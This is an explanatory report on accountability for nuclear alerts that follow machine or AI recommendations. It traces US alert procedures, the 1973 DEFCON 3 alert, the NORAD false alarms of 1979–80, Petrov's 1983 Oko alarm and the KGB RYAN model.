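# Who is accountable when a nuclear alert follows an AI recommendation

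## Who can raise nuclear readiness, and what it means to answer for it

This report considers a case in which an AI tool recommends a higher nuclear readiness level, an officer agrees, and the threat turns out not to exist. Accountability means the duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. That duty might fall on the officer, on the staff who ran the tool and vouched for it, or on the company that built it. Nobody has publicly reported such an event, so any answer about who is accountable has to draw on similar cases.

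A readiness level is a graded state of preparation for war. An alert decision moves nuclear forces from one level to another and is separate from a decision to launch weapons. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, but many people can order some part of an alert. Even so, most official policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) deals with the launch. NC3 consists of the people, procedures and equipment for warning, making decisions, and sending and carrying out orders.

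### How the United States raises an alert

A move to higher nuclear readiness either starts with a sensor reading and takes minutes, or starts with a political crisis and takes hours or days.

The fullest public account of the fast route is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report that two senators wrote for the Senate Armed Services Committee. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has since replaced Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and much of the equipment is new. The outline of the procedure still seems to hold, as *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a similar series of escalating conferences.

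Satellites first detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars track the missile itself some minutes later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official term for this double check as "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) treat agreement between two sensor systems as a condition for any alert in the United States. Hays, however, thinks that indications from the current warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

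The data go to a warning crew at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attack on North America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes what happened next during the Cold War. NORAD's command director checked with the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a missile display conference, a call among the duty officers of the main command posts. The director then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, and another 78 that duty officers called to evaluate possible threats.

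If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference follows. It brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. The participants work out what the threat is and direct early steps to help the forces survive. Four of these conferences took place between the start of 1979 and mid-1980. The last stage, the missile attack conference, brings in the president. No one had convened one when Hart and Goldwater wrote.

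So forces can reach a higher state of readiness before the president has joined the call. Hart and Goldwater defended this because bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape incoming missiles. SAC's commander, they wrote, "must have the authority to take these modest steps". In practice, until the summer of 1980, even SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Sometimes readiness changed before the formal assessment began. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a declassified record published by the National Security Archive, SAC changed its readiness at 21:30. The threat assessment conference opened at 21:32 and closed five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would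 land in Kamchatka.

The slow route is the chain of command, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) set out in their emergency procedures. It runs from the president to the secretary of defense, then through the Joint Chiefs to the combatant commanders, who each run a major command such as SAC. A 1986 law removed the Joint Chiefs from that chain, and their chairman now advises and passes on orders. Hays writes that the Joint Chiefs coordinate changes of readiness level and transmit them across the services.

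Exactly who may declare a new level is harder to establish. In the 1984 edition of the Joint Chiefs' procedures, censors removed everything under the heading "Authority to Declare". Other sources hint that commanders have real latitude. *DEFCON Levels*, a guide on a veterans' website, draws on Navy training material under which a combatant commander may confirm a "defense emergency", a separate category for major attacks on US forces or allies overseas. In their nuclear doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) call the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations". The safest reading is that the president and the secretary can order any change, that commanders can protect their own forces without asking first, and that the point at which protection becomes a change in national readiness is not public.

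The officer who raises readiness is generally not the officer who judged the threat. Hart and Goldwater asked about merging the two jobs and found no one who wanted to, since both must be done under extreme pressure and each needs a clear head. Keeping them separate is probably safer, but it also means that a commander who puts crews on alert can truthfully say he relied on another command's assessment. Responsibility for the equipment was also split in 1980, when three Air Force commands managed the warning system and a fourth developed new equipment for it. In 2018 the Pentagon made STRATCOM's commander responsible for NC3 as a whole, but *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) argues that this only partly solved the problem of divided responsibility.

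### Readiness levels, and how an alert can provoke

The American scale is DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition. According to The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), the Joint Chiefs introduced it in 1959 so that every command would understand an order to prepare the same way. It runs from DEFCON 5, ordinary peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, when nuclear war is imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs also gave each level a code name for drills, from FADE OUT for level 5 to COCKED PISTOL for level 1. The official details remain classified, but according to Hays, each increase in readiness generally tightens command procedures, adds duties and puts more strain on the whole system.

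US forces rarely reach the upper levels. SAC went to DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hays counts that as the only time US forces have reached that level, though some published lists add the Gulf War of 1991. DEFCON 3 is a less precise tool than its place on the scale suggests. On 11 September 2001 the military went to DEFCON 3 worldwide, knowing that it was poorly suited to a terrorist attack with airliners. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Air & Space Magazine that the authorities chose it as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of US bases (*These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"*).

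An alert can be dangerous even when no one intends to attack. Crews starting bomber engines to escape a strike look much like crews about to deliver one. An adversary who sees this may raise its own readiness as a precaution, which the first side then takes as new evidence of a threat. At worst, one side may conclude that war is coming anyway and that it had better shoot first. In 1981, the Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* said of the previous year's false alarms that mistaken American preparations might cause the Soviet Union to launch a real attack.

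Hart and Goldwater had looked at the same events and denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war. Many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control, lay between a running engine and a nuclear mission. This is a fairly convincing answer to the fear that Americans would launch by mistake. It is much less convincing as an answer to the fear about Soviet reactions, because the steps were all on the American side, where a Soviet commander could not see them.

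Other nuclear states publish less about how they make alert decisions. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system, like the American one, as a vast network under a single decision-maker. The clearest public example of a Russian alert order came on 27 February 2022, three days into the full invasion of Ukraine, when Vladimir Putin told his defence minister and chief of the general staff on television to put the deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". Even specialists were unsure what the order meant in practice. India's Nuclear Command Authority consists of a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, and an Executive Council that supports it. The Indian government has mentioned procedures for various stages of alert, but has not said which officer may move the forces from one stage to the next. In both countries, outsiders can identify the person at the top but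 very few of the people below.

### The alert of October 1973

It is still hard to say who decided on the best-known American nuclear alert since the Cuban missile crisis, even though no computer recommended it. On the evening of 24 October 1973, late in the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon proposing that the two powers send troops together to enforce a ceasefire. He warned that if the Americans would not join in, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. A small group met in the White House that night, including Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser; defense secretary James Schlesinger; Admiral Thomas Moorer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs; and Alexander Haig, the president's chief of staff. At about 11:40 pm Moorer sent out the order for DEFCON 3, which was meant to deter the Soviet Union from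 entering the war.

Nixon was not in the room. Kissinger later said he had asked Haig whether to wake the president, and Haig had said no. Two days after the alert, Nixon told reporters that he had ordered it shortly after midnight, which is later than the time usually given for Moorer's message. Haig may have spoken to Nixon earlier in the evening and taken his general approval as enough. It was one of the worst weeks of the Watergate scandal for Nixon, and reporters asked Kissinger whether the alert was meant to distract from it.

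It is also unclear whether the threat was real. American intelligence had seen Soviet airborne divisions at heightened readiness, but Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the crisis, later wrote that Soviet leaders had no intention of sending troops and were surprised by the American alert. If he was right, the advisers raised nuclear readiness worldwide against an intervention that Soviet leaders had not planned. The alert may still have been a reasonable response to Brezhnev's letter, and the crisis ended quickly.

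The order was probably valid on paper. The Joint Chiefs' 1979 procedures defined the National Command Authorities as the president and the secretary of defense, and Schlesinger was present. But a group made the decision, an admiral transmitted it, and a president who may have been asleep claimed it as his own. This already made it unclear who was accountable, and an AI tool would add more people to the process.

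### Five ways to answer for a decision

Much of the confusion about who "was responsible" in 1973 comes from the word, which covers at least five different things.

The most basic form of responsibility is causation. Moorer caused the alert in the sense that forces moved when he sent the message, and a broken sensor can cause one in the same way. A person is morally to blame only if they knew, or were in a position to know, that the decision was a bad one, and had a real chance to do otherwise. A duty officer who follows a standing instruction within seconds has caused an alert but may deserve no blame.

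Under military discipline, superiors can reprimand an officer, remove him from command or send him before a court-martial for neglect of duty, even if the neglect harmed no one. They can also decline to act when the harm was large. Legal liability means a court imposes a penalty or orders compensation. The doctrine people cite first is command responsibility, which makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. It hardly applies to a false alert, because starting a bomber's engines is not a crime. A civil suit against a manufacturer requires an injured person, and there may be none if the alert ends without incident.

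Political answerability means owing an explanation to a legislature and, in the end, to voters. A president or defence minister can owe one for an alert he never knew about, because it happened under him. In 1973 this was the only kind of answerability anyone met, at press conferences, and nobody faced a court or a disciplinary board.

Accountability in the strict sense covers the last three, because each involves a body that can demand an explanation and act on it. Causation and blame can be grounds for holding someone to account, but a person can clearly be to blame and never have to explain their actions.

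### Officers, technical staff and vendors

A senior officer here means a commander or staff chief with authority to order a change of readiness or to recommend one to political leaders. Technical staff are the operators, maintainers, testers and certifiers who run a system and vouch for its output. Hays describes a formal certification process meant to establish that a nuclear warning system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack, and today's main warning satellites have passed it. He also warns that newer networks, which mix military and commercial satellites, are going into service faster than people are working out how to certify them.

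A vendor is a company that builds or supplies a system or model under contract. Lockheed Martin, for example, is the primary contractor for the next generation of warning satellites. An integrator often works between the vendor and the military. This is the person or unit that fits a developer's AI system into existing equipment and procedures. The product is usually a decision-support system, which is software that gives assessments or recommendations that a person may accept, change or reject. According to Saltini and colleagues, command centres already use software that shows leaders options and their likely consequences when time is short, though how much of it relies on AI is only partly public.

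Four ideas from philosophy and psychology describe how responsibility can be lost among these parties. One is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, as the group in the White House did in 1973, it is hard to find anyone responsible for it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to discuss learning machines whose behavior their makers and operators cannot fully predict. A responsibility gap occurs when no person can fairly be held responsible for harm caused through a machine. Philosophers dispute whether such cases exist.

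The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who is wrongly blamed when a system he barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s in their work on people using automated decision aids.

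Automation bias is also the reason to distinguish "a human in the loop" from "meaningful human control". A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its output before it takes effect. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the information, time and authority to judge the output and refuse it. A duty officer who has a minute to decide and sees only the tool's conclusion, not the sensor data behind it, is in the loop but lacks meaningful control.

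## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The closest known cases to a nuclear alert following an AI recommendation are the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Faults in NORAD's computer system caused it to send other command posts false reports of Soviet missiles, and in June 1980 American bomber crews twice started their engines in response. The computers were far simpler than any AI tool and made no recommendations, but they gave a conclusion to officers who had only minutes to act on it. Several inquiries later tried to establish what had gone wrong.

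An earlier false warning came in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the warning system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Staff quickly realised that the report was false. The radar had detected a real object and the system had misread it, much as a Soviet satellite system misread sunlight in 1983. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors detected nothing unusual and the errors arose in the computers. These errors were easier to catch because officers could compare the computers' output with the sensor data.

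### 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was introducing new warning computers, the 427M system, and engineers were still testing software on the machines that handled live warnings. Early on 9 November, test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and the computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

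Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the sequence of events in a report to President Carter, which Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's crew could not tell at first that the attack was a simulation, and they began the standard alerting procedures. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had doubts within a minute because they received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD. The warning satellites and radars were working. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them approaching.

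The Pentagon's deputy director for operations opened a threat assessment conference, whose members concluded within six minutes of the first alarm that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a figure of eight minutes, measured from the first alarm to NORAD's own assessment that no attack was under way.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft built for a president to command a nuclear war had taken off without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no one had ordered any nuclear force to a higher level of readiness. But The Harvard Crimson reported in 1981 that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile silos had gone on alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that bomber crews also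 boarded their planes. Brown had the best information but also the strongest reason to play down the event, so the question remains unresolved. He told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures for launching the fighters and the command aircraft, but not who had ordered them into the air.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, but it gives a different number for NORAD's screens that night, and 2,200 looks more like the faulty counts of June 1980.

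### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. No one took any action beyond starting a technical investigation.

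The chip failed again at about 2:26 am on 3 June. The timings below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which was Brown's report to Carter that week. The descriptions of some of the actions come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after first display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
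| Under 2 | SAC: the missiles, which soon disappeared | SAC's controller sent crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles, now land-based | Crews waited in their aircraft with engines off |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly landed already | The duty officer opened a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | No threat | The duty officer closed the threat assessment conference |
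| 33 | No threat | SAC ended its alert |

SAC's senior controller gave the order to start engines under his standing instructions. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, SAC's commander-in-chief then had the engines shut down and kept the crews on board. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off before the senior watch officer at the Pentagon stopped it.

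Pacific Command's equivalent aircraft did take off, because preparing it for launch was a standard part of any threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater found that everyone already believed the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer opened the conference. He opened it to end the incident and make sure all the command posts knew there was no threat. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

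Officers told the two senators that three things had convinced them within minutes that the alarm was false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed any missiles. This was reassuring, but it also meant that the crew best qualified to spot the error could not see the data they were sending.

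NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by putting the computers back into their 3 June configuration, with added software to catch any false message. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back, and the software did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the screen at the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. This time the president's command aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

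The second alert of US bombers in a week resulted from an engineering test on a live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the new software had failed to catch the error, but his report did not mention the attempt to reproduce it.

### The official explanations and the inquiries

After the alarm of November 1979, Pentagon briefings led newspapers to report that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The story persisted, and forty years later UPI (2019) still described a "nearly catastrophic blunder" at the command's headquarters. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion, and the State Department told NATO allies in late November 1979 that the cause was not operator error.

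NORAD's investigators could not establish that anyone had made a mistake. They formed a board like those that examine aircraft accidents and spent four months on tests. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that they had been unable to reproduce the failure. His letter, published by the National Security Archive, left open whether the cause was "human error computer error or a combination of both".

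In December 1979, Senator Hart asked NORAD's staff why anyone was testing software on a live warning system. They told him that they had recognised the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but had been unable to get the money. Brown's report to Carter the month before had not mentioned this. After the alarms, the Air Force found $16 million for a separate test site, and officials completed the approvals, which normally took a year or more, in under two months.

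The public explanation in June 1980, that a 46-cent chip had failed, was correct but incomplete. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown gave President Carter three causes that August. The chip had failed, the software had too few checks to catch the bad data, and NORAD's crew had no way to monitor their outgoing messages. He thought that fixing any one of these beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alerts. The system also had 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the faulty one, all of commercial rather than military quality, and nobody yet knew what had physically gone wrong in the chip.

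Brown was much franker in private than his department was in public. He had told Carter in June that the problem was "very serious" and that officials should be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Other parts of the government seem to have been poorly informed. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each of the June alarms had lasted about three minutes.

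The vendors took part in the investigation, although they had a stake in its findings. Honeywell, which supplied the main computers, checked that its equipment was installed correctly. Ford Aerospace, which had worked on the communications software, analysed the June failures with NORAD's engineers and identified the chip as the cause. Independent laboratories also examined the chip, and a panel of outside computer experts broadly agreed, so there is no particular reason to doubt the finding.

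*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces much of the trouble to 1970, when the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD must use the military's standard command computers. NORAD objected to the machine chosen for its space-tracking centre, but lost. The standard computers were poorly suited to real-time work. NORAD put off 49 warning requirements because it lacked computing capacity, and it spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, on making the standard software work.

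Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move to Colorado, where they could supervise the contractors. In 1977 a review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the Air Force division in charge of development rejected the idea. Two offices signed overlapping contracts with Ford Aerospace, which made it harder to check the company's charges and enforce its obligations. The programme ran years late and cost $80 million to $100 million more than planned. The Air Force still accepted what GAO called a "deficient system" in September 1979, two months before the first alarm.

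GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and weak checks on outgoing messages. It blamed the 1970 order and the divided management for the delays and lack of capacity, but did not find that the senior decisions of that year caused the alarms. Hart and Goldwater also disliked the divided management, but found no evidence that it had contributed to the June alerts. The refusal to pay for a test computer is the decision most clearly linked to an alarm, and neither inquiry identified who made it.

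The two inquiries disagreed about government purchasing rules. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers, and they wanted an exemption. Jack Brooks, the House committee chairman who asked GAO to look into this, has his name on the law behind those procedures. GAO found no link between the rules and the failures. Brooks had an obvious interest in that finding, but the evidence supports it. NORAD's purchasing phase had taken the normal 34 months, and the long delays came afterwards. The Air Force's own inspector general also blamed divided management and the computers imposed on NORAD.

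The two inquiries and the memos to Carter mention no reprimand, dismissal or court-martial of anyone, whether operator, engineer or general. Some people may have been disciplined out of public view, but the publicly known consequences were all technical or organisational. No one had suffered an injury to sue over, and American law protects military contractors from many such claims.

The Soviet Union was the only outside party to demand an explanation, and it received little. In November 1979 Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. He told other American officials that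 such alarms were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

### The repairs, and who had to judge afterwards

Most of the repairs dealt with the faults Brown had listed. NORAD moved its warnings to a backup computer while engineers worked on the main system. The line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning, stronger error checks protected the data, and an alarm sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning went out. The command posts also kept a voice line open so that officers could quickly ask each other what they were seeing.

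The most important change for accountability was to SAC's instructions. Budura (1980), a NORAD officer, set out the new rule in a talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. SAC would not change its readiness until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or SAC received data directly from the sensors. The controller now had to weigh evidence and could make a mistake in doing so. Blaming him for a false alert would have been unfair under the old instructions, which left him no judgement to exercise. The change also gave NORAD's assessment more influence over whether bomber crews moved.

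Reorganisation went more slowly. NORAD took over all its computer contracts in September 1979 and later hired experienced staff to manage them. But in 1985 GAO reported that the system was still producing false events and found no sign of the quarterly progress reports that Congress had recommended. In 1991 the Pentagon still had not appointed one manager accountable for the whole warning system, according to GAO's *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated*.

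### Sagan on blame and learning

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined these alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in a complex system with tightly linked parts, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and that extra safety devices can make this worse. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan added that defense officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape to admitting failings in how they had designed and run the system. Organisations that explain accidents this way learn little from them and come to see their safeguards as foolproof.

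The events of June 1980 fit Perrow's theory very well. The false missile counts appeared in a message sent to check that the warning lines worked. An attempt to find the cause of the first alert triggered the second, and a conference meant to end the alarm led to another aircraft taking off.

Sagan's claim about blame needs some adjustment. The tape story fits it, since an unnamed individual was blamed for something that NORAD could not show anyone had done. But in June officials praised the operators. The White House fact sheet commended staff at every command post, and Brown repeatedly told Carter that human judgement was the system's main protection. Officials could blame a chip instead of an operator, and this drew attention away from the missing error checks and the commercial-grade boards just as well. Praising the operators could serve the same purpose. Brzezinski summarised the November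 report for Carter by saying that the system "has been vindicated", because people had caught the error. By that reasoning, probably no false alarm short of a disaster would have counted against the system.

Sagan was too pessimistic about learning, at least on the narrower technical points. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, SAC's instructions changed within weeks, and the test site removed a real danger. Brown also warned Carter that July that an unrelated malfunction might some day cause another false alert. The weakness was that each repair dealt narrowly with the last failure. In November 1979 Brown had told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. No one seems to have asked what else could put false missiles on SAC's screens before a faulty chip did so seven months later.

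Sagan also argued that these alarms might have gone much worse at a tenser time, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night. This is probably his strongest point. In June 1980 officers could dismiss the display quickly because the sensors showed nothing, but they would not always have had that check. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, so the false report came from the sensor itself. The missiles in the Kuril Islands alarm of March 1980 were real. If the chip had failed that evening, SAC's controller would have seen false missiles on his screen while the sensors were detecting real ones.

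## Two officers who did not act on warnings in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, received a false warning of American missiles. The warning came from satellites, unlike the NORAD alarms. Six weeks later Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, learned that Soviet aircraft were arming during a NATO exercise and advised his commander not to raise American readiness. Both men were right, but their superiors treated them very differently.

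### Petrov and the Oko alarm

Petrov was on duty that night at the command centre for Oko, a system of satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system was new. Its satellites did not fully cover the American missile fields until 1983, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It was also a tense month. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

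The satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Oko's computer should have filtered out such reflections, but its parameters were wrong, according to the technology news site The Register (2013). The computer reported one launch from the United States and then four more.

Most of what outsiders know about the next few minutes comes from Petrov himself, chiefly from an interview in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability rated "highest". After the system reported a fifth missile, the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov had orders to register launches and report them to the country's leaders. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but the protocol clearly required him to go by the computer's readings.

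He had several reasons to doubt them. Radar operators told him that they had detected no missiles, though the protocol treated them only as a support service. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles. The clarity of the alert also made him suspicious, because it had passed 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that was possible. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. He told the BBC that the odds of the alert being real had been about even.

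Many retellings leave out the phone call. The BBC's article first says that Petrov decided not to report to his superiors, then describes him doing so. RTVI reported on an article in the journal *Survival* by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who says Petrov took no action at all. The Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* gives the year as 1984 and the number of missiles as four. Those two errors are minor, but the phone call matters for accountability. By reporting a malfunction to headquarters, Petrov gave his superiors a judgement they could question, whereas staying silent would have taken the decision away from them. He does not mention telling them how unsure he was.

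The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is also hard to prove. The BBC calls Soviet retaliation "almost certain" if he had passed on the alarm. But the Advisory Board thought no more than three political leaders could authorise a launch, and that missile crews needed special codes from them. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had kidney failure at the time.

An alert was perhaps a more likely first result than a launch. The Soviet military had four readiness levels: constant combat readiness, increased combat readiness, threat of war and full combat readiness. In January 1983 it added a special condition for a surprise attack in progress, which commanders could apply at any of the four levels. Forces would then disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch. An alarm from Petrov could have set off these steps while the decision to launch remained with Andropov and his defence minister.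 There is no public evidence of what they would have done.

### The reprimand

Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units, was the first senior officer to hear about Petrov's decision. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, Votintsev praised him and promised him a reward. Petrov never got the reward, and within days he received an official reprimand for not keeping his logbook properly during the alarm.

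Petrov thought the real reason was to avoid embarrassing others. If the army had decorated him, he said, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the people who had developed the warning system. A longer version of the quotation in the AI Incident Database includes the "renowned academicians" who had received billions in funding. Unlike a reprimand over paperwork, a medal would have required an official statement that the computer was wrong, which might have led someone to ask who had built it and who had accepted it for service.

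This is plausible, but it is Petrov's own interpretation. The Soviet inquiry's records do not seem to be public, and he appears to have accepted that the log was faulty. Accounts of the damage to his career also vary. The Register wrote in 2013 that he was very nearly demoted and missed a promotion, but according to one report in the AI Incident Database, he was demoted. He left the military in 1984 and became a senior engineer at the institute that had created the warning system, which does not fit well with the claim that the system's designers had ruined him.

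The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and Votintsev mentioned Petrov in his memoirs. Petrov told the BBC that he had kept quiet for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the army. He disliked being called a hero. "Nonsense!" he told a reporter, according to Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). "I was just doing my job."

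The only documented punishment fell on the operator, Petrov. No available account mentions a designer, tester or general being held accountable for the faulty filter. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which an operator is blamed for a machine's failure, but Petrov had stopped the failure from spreading and was punished for how he wrote it up.

### RYAN and the computer that scored the balance of power

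Soviet leaders had another source of warning besides Oko. In 1981 their intelligence services began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack (CIA, 1997). The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. It included a computer model that the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had developed in the mid-1970s and put into use in 1979.

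Most of the public detail about the model comes from the Advisory Board, which relied on secret sources and calls some of its facts "reported". The model compared the overall strength of the two superpowers and did not detect missiles. It was built on the theory that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it got far enough ahead. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic factors, based on what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

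The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | What the KGB's experts took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's actual result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the country would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received monthly reports. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One partly blacked-out passage in the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of that point. But the Advisory Board found no link between the model and any military operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores.

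How far the model affected readiness is therefore uncertain. According to a CIA study on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's website, a KGB computer program was the source of an early 1981 estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Soviet forces did become readier in those years. Missile submarines on duty had been required to be able to fire within four hours of an order, and by the middle of the decade they could fire within 20 minutes. But nobody has produced an order that cites the model, and Soviet leaders had many other reasons to worry, such as the new American missiles due in Europe at the end of 1983. The Advisory Board suspected that a seemingly scientific number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. This is a sensible guess, but it does not establish that the model's score led them to change the readiness of any forces.

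People ran the search for signs of attack, and its weaknesses are much better documented. KGB officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. A KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 lists 292 indicators of a possible attack, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Moscow asked its London officers to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and to look out for blood drives.

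None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent in what they could find. When they passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised it as especially interesting. A newspaper item about cruise missiles reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The Advisory Board described a self-reinforcing cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried. This was a case of the problem of many hands, because each officer could truthfully say that he had only answered the questions Moscow asked.

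### Able Archer and the Soviet air alert

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In November 1983, NATO used new message formats, and for the first time the script moved its forces from normal readiness through each stage to a general alert. Most of this took place on paper, though some American aircraft rehearsed with realistic dummy warheads.

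The Soviet response was much stronger than usual. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Moscow told KGB officers in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. The alert ended on about 11 November, when the exercise ended.

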